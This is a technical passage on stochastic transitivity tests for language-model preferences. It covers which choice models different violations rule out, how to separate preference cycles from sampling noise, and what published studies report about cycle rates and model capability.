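The left side has the same distribution for every pair, and that distribution is symmetric around zero because swapping two draws from the same source doesn't change the distribution of their difference. Therefore $p(x,y)=F(\mu(x)-\mu(y))$, where $F$ is the same increasing function for every pair and $F(0)=1/2$.

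Now suppose $p(x,y)\ge 1/2$ and $p(y,z)\ge 1/2$. Then $\mu(x)-\mu(y)$ and $\mu(y)-\mu(z)$ are both nonnegative, so their sum, $\mu(x)-\mu(z)$, is at least as large as either of them. Therefore $p(x,z)$ is at least as large as both $p(x,y)$ and $p(y,z)$, which is the condition called strong transitivity.

The proof covers every model with independent, identically distributed noise, including the Bradley-Terry and equal-variance Thurstone models. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) use a similar argument in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* to prove weak stochastic transitivity, and stress that the noise must be both independent and identically distributed.

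### Unequal variances imply only the moderate form

The unequal-variance Thurstone model divides the gap between two means by $d_{xy}=\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\sigma(y)^2}$ before applying the normal curve $\Phi$. These divisors obey the triangle inequality, $d_{xz}\le d_{xy}+d_{yz}$. To see this, square the right side:

$$(d_{xy}+d_{yz})^2=\sigma(x)^2+2\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(z)^2+2d_{xy}d_{yz}\ \ge\ \sigma(x)^2+\sigma(z)^2=d_{xz}^2.$$

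Let $m$ be the smaller of $p(x,y)$ and $p(y,z)$, suppose it is at least one half, and let $t=\Phi^{-1}(m)$, which is then zero or positive. Both probabilities are at least $m$, so $\mu(x)-\mu(y)\ge t\,d_{xy}$ and $\mu(y)-\mu(z)\ge t\,d_{yz}$. Adding these gives

$$\mu(x)-\mu(z)\ \ge\ t\,(d_{xy}+d_{yz})\ \ge\ t\,d_{xz},$$

and therefore $p(x,z)\ge m$. The psychologist Henry Halff published essentially this argument in 1976.

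An example shows that the strong form can fail. Let $x$ be receiving a horse, $y$ receiving a kayak and $z$ receiving "a pleasant surprise", with means 2, 1 and 0.5 and standard deviations 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The surprise is vague, so its utility varies a lot from draw to draw. The model gives

$$p(x,y)=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{0.71}\right)=0.92,\qquad p(y,z)=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{0.5}{3.04}\right)=0.57,\qquad p(x,z)=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1.5}{3.04}\right)=0.69.$$

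The horse beats the kayak with probability 0.92, the kayak beats the surprise with probability 0.57, and the horse beats the surprise with probability 0.69. Moderate transitivity requires the third probability to be at least 0.57, which it is, but strong transitivity requires at least 0.92. The strong condition fails because the surprise does better against the horse than the kayak does, even though the kayak usually beats the surprise. A Bradley-Terry model that matched the first two probabilities would rank the three outcomes correctly but predict 0.94 for the third, an error of 25 percentage points.

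The unequal-variance model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can produce the triad above, so it can violate strong transitivity. Chawla and colleagues make a common mistake when they count it as a random-utility model and also write that all such models, including Thurstone and Bradley-Terry, satisfy strong transitivity. Their claim is correct under their narrow definition, which requires identically distributed noise, but the unequal-variance model doesn't meet that definition.

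The slip affects which models a test can rule out. Chawla and colleagues measure how far $p(x,z)$ falls below the larger of the other two probabilities and average this shortfall over many triads. An average shortfall too large to be due to chance rules out identically distributed noise of any shape. It doesn't rule out the unequal-variance model, for which the relevant shortfall is below the *smaller* of the two.

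In one of their own examples, they asked GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, which of two people a runaway car should hit. It tends to pick a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. If the underlying probabilities follow the same pattern, they form a cycle, which no set of variances can produce.

### A utility gap divided by a distance

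The proof for unequal variances used the normal curve only as an increasing function, and used the divisors only through the triangle inequality. It therefore covers any model of the form

$$p(x,y)=F\!\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{d(x,y)}\right),$$

where $F$ is increasing, $F(-t)=1-F(t)$, and $d$ is a distance, meaning that it is symmetric, zero only between an outcome and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality. He and Natenzon call this the moderate utility model, and they prove the converse as well. A finite choice matrix has this form if and only if it satisfies moderate transitivity. (Their version of the condition also forbids $p(x,z)$ from exactly equalling the smaller probability unless all three are equal, a difference that no finite data could reveal.)

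Their proof of the converse builds the model directly. Moderate transitivity implies weak transitivity, so the outcomes can be ranked, and each outcome's rank can serve as its utility. For each pair that doesn't tie, the distance is the gap in rank times a factor that grows as the choice probability approaches one half. Dividing the gap by the distance cancels the gap, leaving a strength of preference that orders all pairs as their probabilities do. Including a large constant in every factor ensures that the distances satisfy the triangle inequality except when $y$ ranks between $x$ and $z$. In that case, the inequality holds because of moderate transitivity.

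The distance measures how hard two outcomes are to compare. He and Natenzon retell an example in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child always picks a second bicycle, identical except for a bell, over the first, but still hesitates between the second bicycle and the pony. Strong transitivity forbids this, because a child who is undecided between the first bicycle and the pony would then always have to pick the second bicycle over the pony.

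Real choices show the same pattern. In a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo, people judged which of two rectangles was larger. They picked a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time over one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time over one of a different shape, though the two smaller rectangles had equal areas. According to a 1992 review that He and Natenzon quote, people often violate strong transitivity but rarely violate weak transitivity, so a language model that violated only the strong form would not be unusual.

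Moderate transitivity does not guarantee that a model with a separate variance for each outcome will fit. Such a model can nearly always fit three outcomes, but it can fail with four. For example, suppose a language model is evenly split between a horse and a kayak, and also between a slightly better horse and a slightly better kayak. It picks the better horse over the plain horse 85% of the time and over the plain kayak 67% of the time. Likewise, it picks the better kayak over the plain kayak 85% of the time and over the plain horse 67% of the time.

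These choices satisfy moderate transitivity, but the unequal-variance model can't fit them. The better horse's results require the plain kayak to have a larger variance than the plain horse, and the better kayak's results require the reverse. A Thurstone model with correlated normal draws avoids this contradiction because the two horses' utilities can rise and fall together. Its divisor, the standard deviation of the difference between the two compared utilities, is also a distance, so this model obeys moderate transitivity too.

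A violation of moderate transitivity rules out every Thurstone model with normal draws, whatever the variances and correlations. Suppose the language model picks the horse over the kayak with probability 0.73, the kayak over the \$10 with probability 0.73, and the horse over the \$10 with probability 0.62. These preferences contain no cycle, so a utility scale can predict all three majority choices. But any such Thurstone model that fits the first two probabilities must predict at least 0.73 for the third. Adjusting the variances can bring its prediction close to that bound.

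Independent utilities can still produce these numbers if they are not normally distributed. Let the kayak's utility always be 0, let the horse's be positive in 73% of draws, and let the \$10's be negative in 73%. In 53% of draws the horse's utility is positive and the \$10's is negative, so the horse wins. In 39% of draws both have the same sign, and their sizes can be chosen so that the horse wins only 22% of those. The horse then beats the \$10 in 62% of all draws. Such a triad therefore rules out normal utilities but not independent ones.

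### When the ranking changes from draw to draw

In the broadest kind of random-utility model, each answer comes from a complete ranking of the outcomes, and the ranking may differ from one answer to the next. Suppose the language model draws one of these three with equal probability:

- horse, kayak, \$10
- kayak, \$10, horse
- \$10, horse, kayak

The horse ranks above the kayak in two of the three rankings, the kayak above the \$10 in two, and the \$10 above the horse in two. The choice matrix therefore contains a cycle with a probability of 2/3 on each pair, although every draw is transitive. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of answers for the three pairs would give all three outcomes the same score and predict 0.5 for each pair, leaving residuals of 0.17 around the cycle.

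The cycle breaks weak transitivity, so it excludes every model in which the outcome with the higher fixed utility usually wins. It also excludes independent utilities, whatever their distributions. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) gives a simple test due to Stanisław Trybuła. When at least two of $p(x,y)$, $p(y,z)$ and $p(z,x)$ are one half or more, independent utilities can produce the three numbers if and only if the smallest plus the product of the other two is at most 1.

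For the rotated rankings this comes to $2/3+4/9=1.11$, which exceeds the limit of 1. A cycle with probability 0.6 on each pair gives 0.96, which is possible. When all three pairs have the same probability, that probability can be at most about 0.618. A weak cycle therefore rules out normal utilities but not necessarily independent ones.

There is one condition on three outcomes that every random-utility model obeys:

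$$p(x,y)+p(y,z)+p(z,x)\le 2.$$

In any single ranking, at most two of the statements "$x$ is above $y$", "$y$ is above $z$" and "$z$ is above $x$" can be true. The three probabilities add up to the average number of true statements per draw, so their sum cannot exceed 2. The rotated rankings reach this limit. The triad with 0.73, 0.73 and 0.62 has a sum of $0.73+0.73+0.38=1.84$. A mixture can reproduce it by drawing the ranking horse, kayak, \$10 in 62% of answers, its reverse in 16%, and the other two rankings in the list above in 11% each.

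A matrix can satisfy this triangle inequality without satisfying weak transitivity, and vice versa. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives the example of $p(x,y)=0.9$, $p(y,z)=0.9$ and $p(x,z)=0.6$. These probabilities satisfy weak transitivity, but $p(x,y)+p(y,z)+p(z,x)$ is 2.2, which exceeds the limit of 2. If $x$ ranks below $y in only 10% of draws, and $y$ below $z$ in only 10%, then $x$ can rank below $z$ in at most 20%, so every random-utility model needs $p(x,z)$ to be at least 0.8. Violations like this suggest that something about the pair itself makes the comparison hard, or that an outcome's utility changes with the alternative it is compared with. The latter is a real possibility for a language model, because it computes its logits afresh for every prompt.

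Any triad that satisfies moderate transitivity also satisfies the triangle inequality, which limits what an analyst can conclude when only the strong form fails. The triad with the pleasant surprise came from unequal variances, but a mixture of rankings could produce the same three numbers. Si finds this ambiguity in human data on snacks. Pooled over many people, KitKat beats M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat beats Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. Chocolate and fruit may be hard to compare, or each person may have a firm ranking, with 39% of people putting Fruit Snacks above KitKat. In this experiment and one other, Si finds that differences between people explain the failures better than difficulty of comparison does.

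Song and colleagues point out that a mixture of rankings can produce a choice matrix for up to five outcomes if and only if the matrix satisfies the triangle inequality in every triad. For six outcomes, He and Natenzon describe a matrix that satisfies moderate transitivity, and therefore the triangle inequality, but that no random-utility model can produce. A triad that violates the inequality rules out every random-utility model, but with more than five outcomes, a matrix can pass in every triad without any such model fitting it.

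Fitting a random-utility model in this broad sense is also only weak evidence of coherence. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, give the example of a politician who tosses a coin on each issue to decide whether to take the Republican or the socialist side. This behaviour fits the model perfectly, but few people would call it rational. Among 26 human subjects in choice experiments, they find four whose choices violate weak transitivity but are consistent with a random-utility model. The equivalent result for a language model would be that each answer follows some ranking, but no single utility scale describes all the answers.

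### From violation to model

The table applies to true choice probabilities. Observed frequencies can violate any of these conditions by chance, so statisticians have developed formal tests such as the one in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026). "Mixture" means a mixture of rankings, and "multidimensional" means a model in which different comparisons depend on different aspects.

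| Violation | Models excluded | Models still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds do not add up, but strong transitivity holds | Bradley-Terry | Equal-variance Thurstone; Bradley-Terry with a constant lapse rate or position effect; all models further down |
| Four outcomes break the gap condition, but strong transitivity holds | Every model with independent, identically distributed noise | Unequal-variance Thurstone; mixture; multidimensional |
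| Strong fails, moderate holds (0.92, 0.57, 0.69) | Every model with independent, identically distributed noise | Unequal-variance or correlated Thurstone; mixture; multidimensional |
| Moderate fails, no cycle, triangle inequality holds (0.73, 0.73, 0.62) | Every Thurstone model with normal draws; any utility gap divided by a distance | One ranking with pair-specific difficulty; some independent non-normal utilities; mixture; multidimensional |
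| Cycle, triangle inequality holds (2/3 on each pair) | Every model with one ranking; independent utilities if the cycle fails Trybuła's test | Mixture; multidimensional; independent non-normal utilities if the cycle is weak |
| Triangle inequality fails, no cycle (0.9, 0.9, 0.6) | Every random-utility model, including every mixture | One ranking with pair-specific difficulty; multidimensional models outside the random-utility family; utilities that depend on the alternative |

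## How can cycles and transitivity violations be told from sampling noise?

Even when a language model's true choice probabilities satisfy strong transitivity, a finite sample will contain some cycles, because the less likely option in a pair is sometimes chosen more often. An analyst therefore needs to know how many violations chance alone would produce before treating them as evidence against a single utility scale.

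### Counting cycles from win totals

The simplest statistic is the number of triads that form a cycle. Suppose every pair has a majority winner, and let $w(x)$ be the number of outcomes that $x$ beats. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one outcome beats the other two. In a cycle, none does. Since $x$ beats both members of $w(x)[w(x)-1]/2$ pairs, adding up this number over all outcomes gives the number of triads without a cycle. For $N$ outcomes, the number of cycles is therefore

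$$c=\frac{N(N-1)(N-2)}{6}-\sum_x\frac{w(x)\,[w(x)-1]}{2}.$$

For example, suppose five outcomes have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Of their ten triads, $6+1+1=8$ have no cycle, so the other two are cycles.

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency, $1-c/c_{\max}$. The largest possible number of cycles, $c_{\max}$, is $(N^3-N)/24$ for odd $N$ and $(N^3-4N)/24$ for even $N$. The coefficient is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. In the example, $c_{\max}$ is 5, so the coefficient is 0.6.

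If a coin flip decides each pair, two of a triad's eight equally likely patterns are cycles, so a quarter of triads are cycles on average. Kendall's coefficient of consistence then averages 0.5 with five outcomes but about 0.006 with 500, because with 500 the largest possible share of cycles is only just above a quarter. A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore far above chance for 500 outcomes but no better than chance for five.

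Five hundred outcomes form 20,708,500 triads, so a cycle rate of 1% means about 207,000 cycles and a Kendall coefficient of consistence of 0.96. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triads on average, or about 5.2 million, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. A language model with a cycle rate of 24.9% would be ten standard deviations below that average, so a rate below the coin-flip rate on a list this long shows only that the choices aren't random.

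The formula assumes that every pair has a winner, so ties need a separate rule. For basketball results, Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, count three teams as a cycle if each wins at least half its games against the next. Under this rule, any triad with two or more ties is a cycle. In Autenrieth's data on teaching scenarios, 1,018 of GPT-5.1's 10,296 pairs were exact ties. If those ties were scattered at random, about 2.7% of triads would contain two or more and count as cycles for that reason alone.

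### Near-ties and the choice of null

Most chance cycles come from outcomes that lie close together. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.55 for $x$ over $y$, 0.55 for $y$ over $z$ and 0.60 for $x$ over $z$. There is a clear ranking, but with 20 answers per pair, and ties broken at random, the majority choices form a cycle about 17% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.90, a cycle appears in fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples.

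The expected number of chance cycles therefore depends on how many outcomes have similar utilities, and no fixed rate, including the coin-flip rate, accounts for this. The parametric bootstrap described earlier, with the number of cycles as its statistic, is a better null.

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, used both nulls. They asked eight language models which of two films they preferred, with 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model, and counted cycles among triads in which they had asked about all three pairs. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of these triads were cyclic, depending on the model. Coin flips would give 25%, and simulations from each model's fitted Bradley-Terry scores gave between 16.1% and 19.9%. The simulated rates are high because the study deliberately queried films with similar scores, so many of the complete triads consist of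 films that are hard to separate. A rate of 12% is therefore lower than the fitted scale predicts here, though it would be alarming in a random sample of triads from a widely spread list.

Even with the right null, a test based on the cycle count can easily miss real cycles. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with 10 comparisons per pair and built in two overlapping cyclic triads. At the 5% level, a test based on the cycle count detected the cycles in 7.8% of the simulated data sets, though it would reject in 5% even if there were none. A test based on the squared residuals of all pairs detected them in 81.8%. The count uses only the winner of each pair, and a few real cycles hardly change the total among 4,060 triads. These simulations used real-valued data, such as points margins, which carry more information than A-or-B answers. For the Bradley-Terry model, Singh and Davidov suggest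 the analogous sum $\sum n(f-\hat p)^2$, where $n$ is the number of answers for a pair, $f$ the observed frequency and $\hat p$ the prediction. They consider it a stopgap because it doesn't fully account for binary answers.

### The mean strong-transitivity deficit

Chawla and colleagues use a statistic that keeps the size of each violation. For 50 items, the test works as follows:

1. Average each item's win frequencies against the other 49. This average is its Borda score, $b$, named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda.
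2. Label the members of every triad so that $b(x)\ge b(y)\ge b(z)$, and compute how far $p(x,z)$ falls short of the larger of the other two frequencies, counting a surplus as zero. The average over all 19,600 triads is the mean deficit:
$$D=\text{average of }\max\{\max[p(x,y),p(y,z)]-p(x,z),\;0\}.$$
3. Plot the win frequency of each pair against the gap between its two Borda scores, and fit the curve that comes closest to the points without ever falling. The curve must pass through one half at a gap of zero, but otherwise its shape is free.
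4. Read a probability for each pair off the curve, simulate 1,000 data sets with the real number of answers per pair, and compute $D$ for each.
5. Report the share of simulated deficits that are at least as large as the observed one.

The simulation is necessary because $D$ counts shortfalls but not surpluses, so noise pushes it above zero. For example, a triad that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.845, has a true shortfall of zero, but with 20 answers per pair its expected shortfall is about 0.015. Chawla and colleagues report several excess deficits (the observed $D$ minus the simulated average) of about that size, so a raw deficit would be hard to interpret.

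Pooling different wordings and option orders could also create a deficit if each wording had its own ranking. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, fitting a new curve each time. They reject the null in almost every case.

How much that rejection means depends on the null. A model with equal noise predicts that choice probabilities depend on the utility gap, but the simulation makes them depend on the Borda gap. Chawla and colleagues justify the substitution with an approximation that holds when utilities are close together. When utilities are spread out, Borda scores cluster at the ends of the scale, because an outcome near the top wins nearly all its comparisons.

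Suppose a language model follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the scores of many outcomes are spread evenly from $-4$ to 4. Outcomes with scores of 4 and 3 have Borda scores of 0.913 and 0.836, a gap of 0.077, and the better one wins 73% of the time. In the middle of the scale, the same Borda gap corresponds to a score gap of only 0.64, and the better outcome wins 66% of the time. A single curve from Borda gap to win probability gives both pairs the same probability, so the null is wrong even though the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. The effect on the p-value isn't obvious. An analyst could measure it by simulating answers from a Bradley-Terry fit, running all five steps on them, and checking how often the test rejects at the 5% level.

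The curve also assumes equal noise for every outcome, so a rejection does not rule out the unequal-variance Thurstone model, as the previous section explained. To test that model too, the analyst could simulate from an unequal-variance fit instead of from the curve, or replace the inner maximum in $D$ with a minimum.

$D$ also misses some cycles. Let $p(x,y)=0.4$, $p(y,z)=0.4$ and $p(x,z)=0.6$, and suppose that results against other outcomes still lead the Borda scores to rank $x$ first and $z$ last. The majority choices form a cycle, since $y$ beats $x$, $z$ beats $y$ and $x$ beats $z$, but the formula gives $\max(0.4-0.6,\,0)=0$. This makes the test less sensitive but doesn't cause false alarms, because the simulated deficits miss the same kind of cycle.

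Chawla and colleagues use "MST" to mean a multiplicative cycle residual, not moderate stochastic transitivity. The name refers to Luce's product rule. The equal-variance Thurstone model violates that rule but satisfies strong, and therefore moderate, stochastic transitivity, so a positive "MST" value is not evidence that moderate transitivity is violated.

### A test that can confirm a single ranking

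Most tests of transitivity, including the one above, use transitivity as the null hypothesis. If such a test doesn't reject it, the choices may be transitive, or there may be too few answers to tell. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* instead uses the null hypothesis that weak transitivity fails somewhere, so a rejection is evidence for a single ranking.

The test needs a measure of how strongly the answers to a pair contradict an even split. It uses the square of the deviance residual for a prediction of one half:

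$$E(f)=2n\,[\,f\log 2f+(1-f)\log 2(1-f)\,].$$

A triad in which $x$ usually beats $y$, $y$ usually beats $z$, and $x$ usually beats $z$ can be turned into a violation in two ways. One is to lower $p(x,z)$ to one half, and the size of this change is $E$ for that pair. The other is to lower both $p(x,y)$ and $p(y,z)$ to one half, and the size of this change is the sum of $E$ for those two pairs. The test statistic is the size of the smallest such change over all triads, or zero if the majority choices already contain a cycle. At the 5% level, the test rejects when the statistic exceeds 4.23.

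For example, suppose the frequencies are 0.65 for $x$ over $y$, 0.65 for $y$ over $z$ and 0.75 for $x$ over $z$. With 20 answers per pair, the likelihood-ratio statistics for the two changes are 5.2 and 3.7. The smaller is below 4.23, so the data don't confirm a ranking even for these three outcomes. With 100 answers per pair and the same frequencies, the smaller statistic is 18.3, well above 4.23.

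The hardest violation to recognise has two ties, where each choice has a probability of exactly one half, and a third pair in which the same outcome is always chosen. Small fluctuations in the tied pairs can make such data look like a ranking. The critical value of 4.23 comes from this worst case and does not depend on the number of outcomes. An earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues assumes that every probability differs from one half by at least a preset margin. In simulations of the worst case, its rate of false confirmations rose well above 5% as the number of answers grew, while the likelihood-ratio test's rate stayed close to 5%.

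If a triad contains two exact ties in the observed frequencies, the statistic is zero for the whole matrix. Autenrieth's 1,018 tied pairs cover only 144 scenarios, so some pairs must share a scenario and therefore a triad. The test could not confirm a ranking for GPT-5.1, however orderly its other choices were. When the ties come from choosing by position, this result is correct for the pooled answers but reveals little about the content of the scenarios.

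### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor can provide evidence for or against transitivity. It compares two models by the probability each gives to the observed answers, averaged over all the choice probabilities the model allows. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) computes one Bayes factor for weak transitivity and another for a mixture of transitive rankings, each against an unconstrained model that allows any choice probabilities. The paper treats a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the transitive model, a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

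If the unconstrained model gives equal weight to all possible choice probabilities, the Bayes factor for weak transitivity is the probability that the condition holds given the data, divided by its probability before the data. Suppose $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$, each in 12 of 20 answers. For each pair, the probability that the true value is above one half is then 0.81. The probability that the three true values form a cycle is $0.81^3+0.19^3$, or about 0.54, which leaves 0.46 for weak transitivity. Its probability before the data was 0.75, so the Bayes factor is about 0.62 and the cycle is inconclusive. With 36 of 60 answers for each pair, the factor drops to about 0.23, which counts as substantial evidence against a single ranking.

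The same calculation limits the evidence *for* transitivity. The final share can't exceed 1, so the factor can't exceed $1/0.75=1.33$ for three outcomes or 2.67 for four. No amount of data on so few outcomes can reach 3.16. Song and colleagues avoid this by using sets of five gambles, for which about 12% of all possible choice probabilities satisfy weak transitivity and about 5% fit a mixture of rankings, so the ceilings are roughly 8.5 and 20. When a language model's choices comfortably satisfy both conditions, the mixture gets the higher factor because it allows fewer patterns. This may help explain why the mixture was usually preferred in their experiment. That preference isn't evidence that the language models switched between rankings.

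These shares shrink quickly as the number of outcomes grows, and the calculation becomes difficult. An analyst with 500 outcomes would have to apply Bayes factors to small subsets of them chosen before looking at the answers.

### Splitting choices into a scale and a cyclic part

A deficit or a Bayes factor can reveal a problem without locating it. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split the strength of preference in each pair into a part that fits a scale and a part that runs in circles. Applied to the log-odds $L(x,y)$ of a complete choice matrix, the method gives each outcome a score equal to its average log-odds against all $N$ outcomes, counting the comparison with itself as zero:

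$$s(x)=\frac1N\sum_y L(x,y),\qquad C(x,y)=L(x,y)-[s(x)-s(y)].$$

The cyclic part, $C$, is zero for every pair exactly when log-odds add up across every triad, as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

In an earlier example, a language model chose the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the \$10 and the horse over the \$10, each 75% of the time. All three log-odds are 1.10. The scores are 0.73 for the horse, 0 for the kayak and $-0.73$ for the \$10, which give log-odds of 0.73 for each of the first two pairs and 1.46 for the third. The cyclic part is the remainder, 0.37 each for the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the \$10 and the \$10 over the horse.

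In the example, the cyclic part is not zero, but the choices contain no cycle. Singh and Davidov show that, for three evenly spaced outcomes, the size of the cyclic part relative to one step on the scale determines which grades of transitivity hold. Strong transitivity fails if the cyclic part is more than half a step, and a cycle appears only if it is more than two steps. The cyclic part in the example is exactly half a step, the largest value that strong transitivity allows. A statistically significant cyclic part therefore counts against the Bradley-Terry model, but the analyst has to check its size before concluding that no single ranking exists.

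Finding the triads responsible is harder than detecting a cyclic part, because different sets of triads can produce the same pattern. For example, a cycle among outcomes 1, 2 and 3 has the same effect as a suitable combination of cycles in the three triads that contain outcome 4 and two of those outcomes. Singh and Davidov therefore look for the smallest set of triads that explains the data. They test each pair for a non-zero cyclic part and mark the pairs where they detect one. They then add the triads with three marked pairs, then those with two, then those with one, stopping as soon as the remaining residuals are consistent with noise. Finally, they remove any unnecessary triads.

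Singh and Davidov applied their method to a season of English Premier League football, in which each of 20 teams played every other team twice. A test of the residuals rejected a single scale (p below 0.001), but two matches per pair were too few to identify the triads responsible. The lasso, a standard technique for choosing a small set of explanatory variables, selected none of the 1,140 triads, while their method selected three. In their simulations, identifying the right triads also took many more comparisons per pair than detecting a departure from a single scale.

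The method assumes real-valued measurements, such as a difference in expected goals, and Singh and Davidov only sketch a version for binary choices. Log-odds computed from token probabilities are real-valued, so they would suit the original version, and several wordings of each question could provide the repeated measurements. However, the method treats deviations between repetitions as independent noise, and a change of wording may shift the log-odds of many pairs in the same direction.

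### How many answers per pair

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether $p(x,z)$ is 0.50 or 0.45, which can decide whether a triad is a cycle. The standard error of the observed frequency is 0.11 with 20 answers, more than twice the difference in question, and 0.025 with 400 answers. Even with 400, a two-sided test at the 5% level would miss a true value of 0.45 about half the time. The number of answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is

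$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\times\sqrt{0.45\times0.55}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 780.$$

To establish a cycle, the analyst must show that all three choice probabilities lie on the side of one half that the cycle requires. If each is 0.55 in the direction of the cycle, about 960 answers per pair give an 80% chance that all three pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. This assumes the triad was chosen in advance. Searching all pairs of 500 outcomes for cycles requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number to about 4,300 answers per pair.

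Even 780 answers for each of the 124,750 pairs would take about 97 million queries. Pooling answers across pairs is more practical. Forty pairs with 20 answers each give 800 answers, enough to detect an average residual of 0.05 across the group, provided the analyst chose the group and the direction of the effect beforehand. The mean deficit and the sum of squared residuals pool information in a similar way, so they can detect misfit even when no single triad provides convincing evidence of it.

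### Adaptive sampling and temperature 0

Adaptive sampling concentrates queries on pairs with similar fitted utilities, which disrupts most of these tests. The win-total formula requires an answer for every pair, so the analyst can count cycles only in triads whose three pairs all have answers. Those triads tend to contain close outcomes, so the null distribution must come from the same pairs, as in the film study.

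Adaptive sampling distorts Borda scores more. It mostly pairs outcomes with others near them on the scale, so outcomes near the top and outcomes near the bottom both win about half the time. The scores then no longer rank the outcomes, and the deficit and its null lose their meaning. Chawla and colleagues avoid this problem by querying every pair. The likelihood-ratio test also needs every pair, with the same number of answers for each. Bayes factors can be computed from unequal numbers of answers, but a pair without answers contributes only the starting assumptions.

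Residual-based tests can handle uneven sampling if the analyst restricts them to well-sampled pairs. Singh and Davidov simulated a very uneven design in which some pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and most had two or three. A test that summed over all pairs detected a single weak cyclic triad 10.7% of the time, compared with 67.8% when the sum included only pairs with at least 10 comparisons. But the included pairs must form closed triads. If the queries link the outcomes in a chain or a branching tree, some set of scores fits every log-odds exactly, so the test cannot detect any misfit.

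Temperature 0 causes a different problem, because a language model then gives nearly the same answer every time. When Jee and Shaw repeated questions ten times, the share of answers that matched the majority averaged at least 95.9% for every language model, and three models never varied. Twenty copies of an answer carry about as much information as one, but the formulas treat them as independent. With one answer per pair, the likelihood-ratio statistic can't exceed 1.4, which is too small to confirm anything. If the analyst enters 20 copies, it can reach 27.7 and appear to confirm a ranking strongly. Copies distort a Bayes factor too. If single answers to three pairs form a cycle, the Bayes factor for weak transitivity is 0.75, which is inconclusive. With 20 copies of each answer, it falls to about two in a million.

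The mean deficit has the same problem. A fixed answer that contradicts the scale enters the data as 20 losses out of 20, which a simulation with independent draws would almost never produce. It is safest to count each distinct prompt once and to get repetitions by varying the wording and option order.

If a model's answers never vary at temperature 0, a cycle reflects how the model answers those particular prompts, not sampling noise. This may partly explain why the film study found fewer cycles than its null predicted, since the Bradley-Terry simulation adds random reversals that a model with fixed answers need not make. But temperature 0 also turns a probability of 0.51 into a choice the model makes every time, so a cycle of three near-ties looks the same as a cycle of three firm preferences. Only token probabilities or answers sampled at a higher temperature can distinguish them.

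## What have transitivity tests found in language models?

Published cycle rates for language models range from below 1% to about 15%, while Chawla and colleagues reject a single scale with equal noise in almost every test. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ in how far apart the outcomes are, how many answers they collect per pair and which triads they count. Each difference can change a cycle rate severalfold.

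### Cycles and capability

Mazeika and colleagues randomly sampled triads from the choices among their 500 outcomes and computed how often the three choices in a triad formed a cycle. The rate fell steeply as scores on the MMLU exam rose, and was below 1% for the largest of their 23 models. They conclude that more capable models have more transitive preferences.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend when choices had a consequence. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging in capability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. Each model picked one of two questions to answer, or one of two professional tasks to work on, and then had to start on it. Comparisons were made only within groups. There were 20 groups of ten questions, giving 2,400 triads, and 20 groups of nine tasks, giving 1,680. For the questions, the correlation between capability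 and cycle rate was $-0.67$.

Both studies also found that more capable models are more decisive, and greater decisiveness alone lowers the cycle rate. The table shows this effect for a language model whose choices among three evenly spaced outcomes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The last column uses the majority of 20 answers, with ties broken at random.

| Score gap between neighbours | Cycles with 1 answer per pair | Cycles with 20 answers per pair |
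| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 12.7% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.4% | practically none |

One scale describes the choices perfectly in every row. A falling cycle rate may therefore mean that larger models' choices fit one order better, or only that the gaps between outcomes are wider. An analyst could distinguish these explanations by comparing each model's cycle rate with the rate in simulations from its own fitted scale.

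The table also shows that, for the same model and outcomes, asking about each pair 20 times instead of once could reduce the reported cycle rate from 13% to almost zero. Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 and apparently asked about each pair once, so noise alone could account for many of their cycles.

Position effects could account for more. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random, its choices are effectively random and 25% of triads are cycles. Wang and colleagues count cycles in the raw choices, and position strongly affects some of their models' choices. Between two equally attractive professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first 257 times as often as the second. Models that reason before answering had much smaller position effects on average, and most of the highly capable models in the sample reason this way.

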